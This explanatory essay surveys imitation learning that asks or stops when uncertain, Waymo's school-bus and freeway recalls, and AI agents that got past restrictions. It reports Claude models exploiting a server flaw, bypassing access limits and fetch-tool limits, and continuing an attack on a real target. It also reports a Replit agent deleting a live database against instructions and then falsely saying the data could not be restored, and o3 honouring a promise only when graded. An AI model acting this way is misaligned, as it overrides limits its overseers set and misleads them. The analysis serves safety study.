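The imitator may keep asking questions forever, but the sum of its cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, so its questions must become rarer. Making α ten times smaller multiplies the bound on this sum by 1,000.

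Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency. An employee chooses restaurant features for three clients, each of whom leaves for good once the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. Some clients insist on a Michelin star every time. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

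This is far better than the theorem guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be informative for a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee about unlikely events is also weak in practice. It depends on the logarithm of the event's probability, so making an accident a million times less likely under the demonstrator tightens the bound only modestly.

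The proof assumes that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The engineer also has to set α well below the initial weight of the true model without knowing which model that is. The guarantee about unlikely events requires that an action have the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator also has to be available whenever a question comes up.

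### How far the questions can fade

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use similarity between situations instead of a list of weighted models. They assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in the worst case a learner must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a family that a machine could learn in a world without catastrophes. The learner can then ask the mentor about unfamiliar situations and act alone in familiar ones. As the task gets longer, both the share of steps on which it asks and the total added risk of catastrophe approach zero. The total matters because even if the average risk per step approached zero, a catastrophe could still be almost certain over a long enough task.

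In later work, Plaut and colleagues add the goal of earning rewards. They prove that a learner with a mentor can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when errors cannot be undone and nobody resets the machine. This avoids the problem of the two bridges because the mentor can show the learner which one to take.

However, learning may be extremely slow. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the learner's total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact description of what it sees.

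### Stopping when the world has changed

An imitator may also have to act in a world that behaves differently from the one in its demonstrations. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then encounters a blizzard. It should pull over rather than attempt a normal turn on ice. The car should rarely stop in the conditions it trained for, and in new conditions it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

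Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, needs two kinds of recording. One contains the expert's observations and actions in the original conditions. The other contains only what the expert saw in the new conditions, such as dashcam video without the steering angles. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find policies that agree with all of the expert's recorded actions, and choose one of them to drive.
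2. Use the recordings from the new conditions to select a small group of the others as validators. A good group disagrees with the driving policy before that policy can depart from the expert.
3. Drive as long as every validator would choose the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose a cart has two possible policies, one that steers by the edge of the path and another that steers by the colour of the grass. Both steer the same way all summer, but they differ when snow covers the grass. The cart then stops because it can't determine which policy matches the expert.

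The number of validators needed depends on how many late stops the engineer will accept, not on the length of the journey. Halving both the unnecessary stops and the shortfall takes about four times as many recordings. For experts who sometimes act at random, the machine adds up the validators' small disagreements along the way and stops when the total passes a threshold.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with 30 demonstrations per task, and the expert took over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much of the gap between the learner and the expert this closed in the changed environment:

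| Task and change | Share of the gap closed | Attempts with a stop in the original environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| *Crazy Climber*, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| *Freeway*, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| *Space Invaders*, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker, motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Stopping on disagreement seems to matter more than choosing the validators carefully, since the chosen group clearly beat a random group of the same size only on the pendulum.

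The method failed when the change didn't lead to unfamiliar situations. After a single shove at the start, the walker's later situations looked normal, and the method closed none of the gap. In one version of *Space Invaders*, handing over to the expert late gave a worse result than letting the learner continue. The theory assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty. It also doesn't limit how often the machine stops in the new conditions, so a car that stopped at every snowfall could meet the theory's requirements.

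A robot from the Technical University of Munich uses a simpler version of this behaviour. The German science news service idw reported in *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (November 2026) that the robot assesses whether it can do its task and stops if it is unsure. A person then works through the movement with it, and the researchers use the recording for further training. Each new skill goes into a separate add-on to the network so that it doesn't overwrite earlier ones. Concentrating on uncertain situations reduced the necessary training by up to 20%. This figure doesn't measure accidents, and the robot's safety still depends on whether it recognizes when it might fail.

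### Rules written after real mistakes

Some errors can be tolerated once but must not be repeated. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes RAX, a system in which a language model controls real robots by writing programs. The model itself never changes. It tries a task, examines what went wrong, and keeps the lessons as notes and program code.

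Three accidents led to lasting rules:

| What happened | Rule for later programs |
|---|---|
| While turning on the spot, a mobile robot hit a cabinet with the back of its base | Check the whole area that the base will sweep before every move |
| The robot overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting | Stand up before lifting |
| A robot arm in an unusual posture hit a camera with its elbow | Use only natural postures and keep the arm away from the cameras |

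The second rule came from the human operator, and the agent stored it. The third affected a later task, in which someone placed a banana in front of the same camera. The agent calculated that its forearm would pass within about a centimetre of the camera, so it asked the operator to move the banana.

The programs can also stop and return control to the language model when a situation doesn't match their assumptions. One program had learned to find a cube under an upturned cup. When the operator put the cube inside an upright cup and then turned the cup over, the program found no covering cup and halted without moving the arm. The agent then added the missing case and completed the task.

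Written rules have an advantage over changes to a neural network because engineers can read, test and correct them. Engineers can also write a rule after a single accident, whereas a network may need many examples. But a rule may be too narrow to cover the next accident. Huang and colleagues describe these incidents but don't measure how many later accidents the rules prevented.

Each of these rules also followed a real mistake. Learning this way may be acceptable when a mistake dents a cabinet, but not when it injures a person. Huang and colleagues propose that robots in a fleet share verified skills, which could spread a safety rule from the robot that had the accident to all the others.

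## What do deployed systems do when something goes wrong?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, can send a correction to every car it owns. In November 2025 it updated 3,067 cars in under two weeks because some had driven past school buses stopped for children. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into why cars were still passing stopped school buses.

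When something goes wrong, a machine can repair the problem, work around it or stop, and so can the company that runs it. Enough public records exist on driverless taxis and AI agents that work on computers to compare these responses. In many recorded cases, the machine carried on when it should have waited.

### How Waymo trains its cars

Waymo's researchers found early on that copying human drivers wasn't enough, even with about 30 million examples, equal to roughly 60 days of continuous driving. In the simulated tests in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a network trained only to imitate these drivers sometimes hit a parked car or got stuck behind it.

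Their remedy resembled Pomerleau's shifted images. They moved the recorded car away from its true position, drew a smooth path back, and trained the network on the result. Some of these synthetic paths led to collisions or off the road, and the researchers added penalties to teach the network to avoid those outcomes, so it learned from mistakes it hadn't made itself. They also hid the car's past movements in some examples so that the network couldn't just continue them. The improved policy handled situations that the clone couldn't, and also drove a real car.

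In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), Waymo trained a driving policy by combining imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning in simulation, which penalised collisions and leaving the road. The researchers sorted the test scenarios by collision risk. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning adds something to imitation, though all the failures happened in a simulator.

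By December 2025, when Waymo published *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, its training used most of the methods on the scale from pure copying to pure trial and error. Waymo trains its driving policy in a simulator, and a model called the Critic evaluates it. The Critic also searches recordings of real driverless trips for poor driving. For each case the Critic finds, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the policy on it, and tests the result in simulation before release. Waymo doesn't publish the scoring rules or how much each part of the training contributes.

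### Moving off too early

The school-bus fault began with a rule that Waymo's cars should not hold up priority vehicles, which include buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear its path.

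The rule about priority vehicles was older than the release and hadn't caused this behaviour before. The new predictions triggered the rule when the requirement to stay still should have come first. The car's software was responding to a problem it had wrongly detected, though to a bystander the car seemed to ignore the bus.

Waymo's monitoring found the earliest known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. Engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and it reached the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

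Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to repair the fault, and its taxis stayed in service throughout. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop running them when children were travelling to and from school. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so and noted that the district had documented 19 incidents. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the new software was good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

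### Did the correction remove the error?

Cars kept passing school buses, and at least one did so for a different reason, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

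The car stopped and asked for help, as a cautious machine should, but the person gave the wrong answer. Correcting the priority rule could not have prevented this, but software that required a second opinion before accepting a "no" might have. A "no" warrants the extra check because a mistaken one could kill a child, while a mistaken "yes" delays an empty car by a minute.

Copying the local drivers wouldn't have helped either. The Waymo car and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus while it was stopped, and four of those five went by while the Waymo car was standing still. A policy that imitated this traffic would have learned to break the law because of a fault in the data, not in the learner.

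Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count of violations had reached 23 by late January and that they had continued after the recall. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release that Waymo blames, they must have had another cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one incident that Austin documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

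This doesn't mean that the update made things worse, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the corrected software has been on the road for much longer. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the two months before the correction and 30 in the ten months after it. Most of the incidents would have happened after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3.

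The actual violation rates aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) notes that the regulator keeps the total confidential, and that opening an inquiry doesn't mean it has found that the repair failed. The article also quotes Waymo's statement that its cars have received no citations since March. Violations continued after the update, though it may have made them rarer and may well have removed the cause that Waymo's engineers identified.

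### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving twice in 2026 after they drove into roadworks. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past signs closing a ramp, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The first restriction lasted until the company had improved how the cars received and responded to information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo imposed the second restriction the next day.

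The company said the cars may not have recognised the roadworks, or may have given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible rule overrode a more important one. New software gave roadworks higher priority, recognised them better and slowed the car when it might be among them. Taxis began returning to the freeways on June 25.

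The fault came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. On November 10, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A new recall covers 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

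Waymo also limited where its cars could drive when they had trouble with floods. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, the company tightened its weather limits and changed the cars' maps, according to NHTSA. These changes made a car less likely to encounter deep water, though it could still misjudge the water if it did.

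Several of these cars detected a problem and slowed or stopped, but then didn't keep waiting. Another recall in November 2026 concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them. Designers of recovery methods tend to focus on getting a machine moving again, but a car also has to detect when the reason for stopping still applies.

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Rivers repeats the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Because all the cars run similar software, a fleet can share a correction quickly, but it can also repeat a particular error many times even if it has few crashes. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks on one day.

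### Agents that went round a restriction

AI agents that work on computers meet barriers of a different kind, such as a login page, a fee or a rule about which tools they may use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes what the company's Claude models did at such barriers. In most of the cases, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic groups them into four kinds:

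- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a payment.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved and gave less detail about each case, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

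Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal, and informed the agencies and the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This response was closer to Waymo's on the freeways than to Waymo's with the school buses, because Anthropic removed the opportunity for error while it worked on the behaviour.

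More serious incidents had happened earlier in 2026, during exercises in which Claude had instructions to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. None tried to hide what it had done. The researchers then edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real rather than simulated. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still attacked.

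That test suggests that better information doesn't always make a model stop. Anthropic has since added a control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

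A wider search of the company's recent test records found no case in which a model broke out of its protected test environment to reach outside systems it shouldn't have. It did find that people had set up some boundaries wrongly and that models had used the gaps. A model may interpret an open gap as permission. These configuration errors are faults in the environment, and training the model is only one way to deal with them.

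### A deleted database

An agent can do more damage when it has access to change things. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. But if the account is roughly right, the agent treated the empty results as a fault it had to repair, and the instruction to leave everything alone didn't stop it.

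The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the database, but if he had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost.

Replit responded by separating agents' development databases from the live ones, and by working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures limit the damage from a mistake even if the agent makes just as many. They also help against causes that nobody has identified yet, which retraining the agent on this one accident might not.

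### Faults and limits

The robots in the LEAF experiments succeeded because they tried another approach after a grasp failed, and a coding agent that gave up at the first error message would be of little use. But the same persistence does harm when the obstacle is a limit someone set on purpose rather than a fault.

An accidental obstacle can be hard to tell apart from a deliberate one. A message that refuses access to a file might mean that a password has expired or that the agent isn't supposed to read the file. A line of cones might be left over from finished work or might protect people who are still in the road. An agent that has learned to treat every refusal as a technical problem will sometimes be right, and those successes will make the habit look useful.

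How sure a machine needs to be depends on what it could damage. Let *p* be the probability that an obstacle is a deliberate limit, *b* the benefit of getting past a mere fault, and *h* the harm of overriding a real limit. Working around the obstacle is better on average than stopping only if

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,h\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad p<\frac{b}{b+h}$$

Suppose an agent is blocked, and pushing past the block would save an hour of work if it is a fault but lose 99 hours if it is a deliberate limit. The agent should go ahead only if the chance of a deliberate limit is below 1%. If the possible gain and loss are both an hour, it can go ahead whenever a fault is more likely. Deleting a live database is close to the first case, and retrying a slow web page is safer than either. When a person can settle the question in five minutes, asking is often better than stopping or carrying on.

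This calculation leaves out the authority of the person who set the limit. The agent should have obeyed Lemkin's instruction even if it had correctly calculated that a change was worthwhile, because it might not have known why he gave the instruction. An agent that weighs every rule against its own estimate of the benefit also depends on that estimate being right. The Waymo cars that moved off in front of school buses had wrongly estimated that they were in the way.

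Training that scores only finished work gives a model no reason to learn the difference between a limit it should respect and an obstacle it should work around. Whether the late version of OpenAI's o3 kept its promise not to use a tool depended largely on what it believed its grader rewarded, so it could evidently recognise a limit but did not reliably respect it.

Training could instead include both kinds of obstacle, for example with a broken tool to replace in half of the tasks and a restriction to report in the other half. An agent that always persisted would fail half of the tasks, and so would one that always stopped. Peng and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless requests for the same reason. In its school-bus correction, Waymo taught the distinction for one situation by ranking the duty to wait above the rule about getting out of the way.

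Developers already test for some of the harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports tests of destructive actions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When the testers supplied the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Supplied openings are a severe test for the same reason they defeat shallow safety training in chatbots. The improvement is large, but the two models differ in many ways, so it can't be attributed to a particular kind of training.

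Anthropic monitored the model's actual use and found that fewer than 0.01% of outputs involved getting around a restriction. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs, and the figure includes only cases the monitoring detected.

### What incident records cannot settle

Records like these can show that a fault existed and whether it came back, but they are weak evidence about which training method is safer. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its engineers corrected the school-bus behaviour by retraining a network, writing a rule or both. The November 2025 release also contained other changes to how cars behave around school buses, so even a clear improvement would have had several possible causes.

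The August 2025 release looks more like an experiment, because the unwanted behaviour appeared soon after one part of the software changed. But the release came out around the start of the school year, when the cars would have begun to meet many more school buses. Waymo's engineers have other evidence for their explanation because they can examine what the software calculated in each case, while outsiders have only the dates and counts.

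The number of recorded failures depends on who is monitoring the systems. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could document violations that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. By late November 2025 it had recorded 19 incidents, while Waymo listed 12 citations across all its cities. Successful recoveries are rarely recorded, and nobody files a report when a taxi waits properly behind a bus or an agent asks before deleting a file, so the records don't show how often machines handle these situations well.

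Companies have better evidence than they publish. Waymo installed its school-bus correction gradually over 12 days, so corrected and uncorrected cars were on the road at the same time. Comparing the two groups would be more informative than counting incidents before and after the correction, provided that both groups encountered enough school buses. But both versions were trained with a mix of imitation and practice on errors, so the comparison wouldn't show which method made the cars safer. To find that out, a company would have to train otherwise identical policies, one with each method, and it would have good reason not to test the less safe one on public roads.
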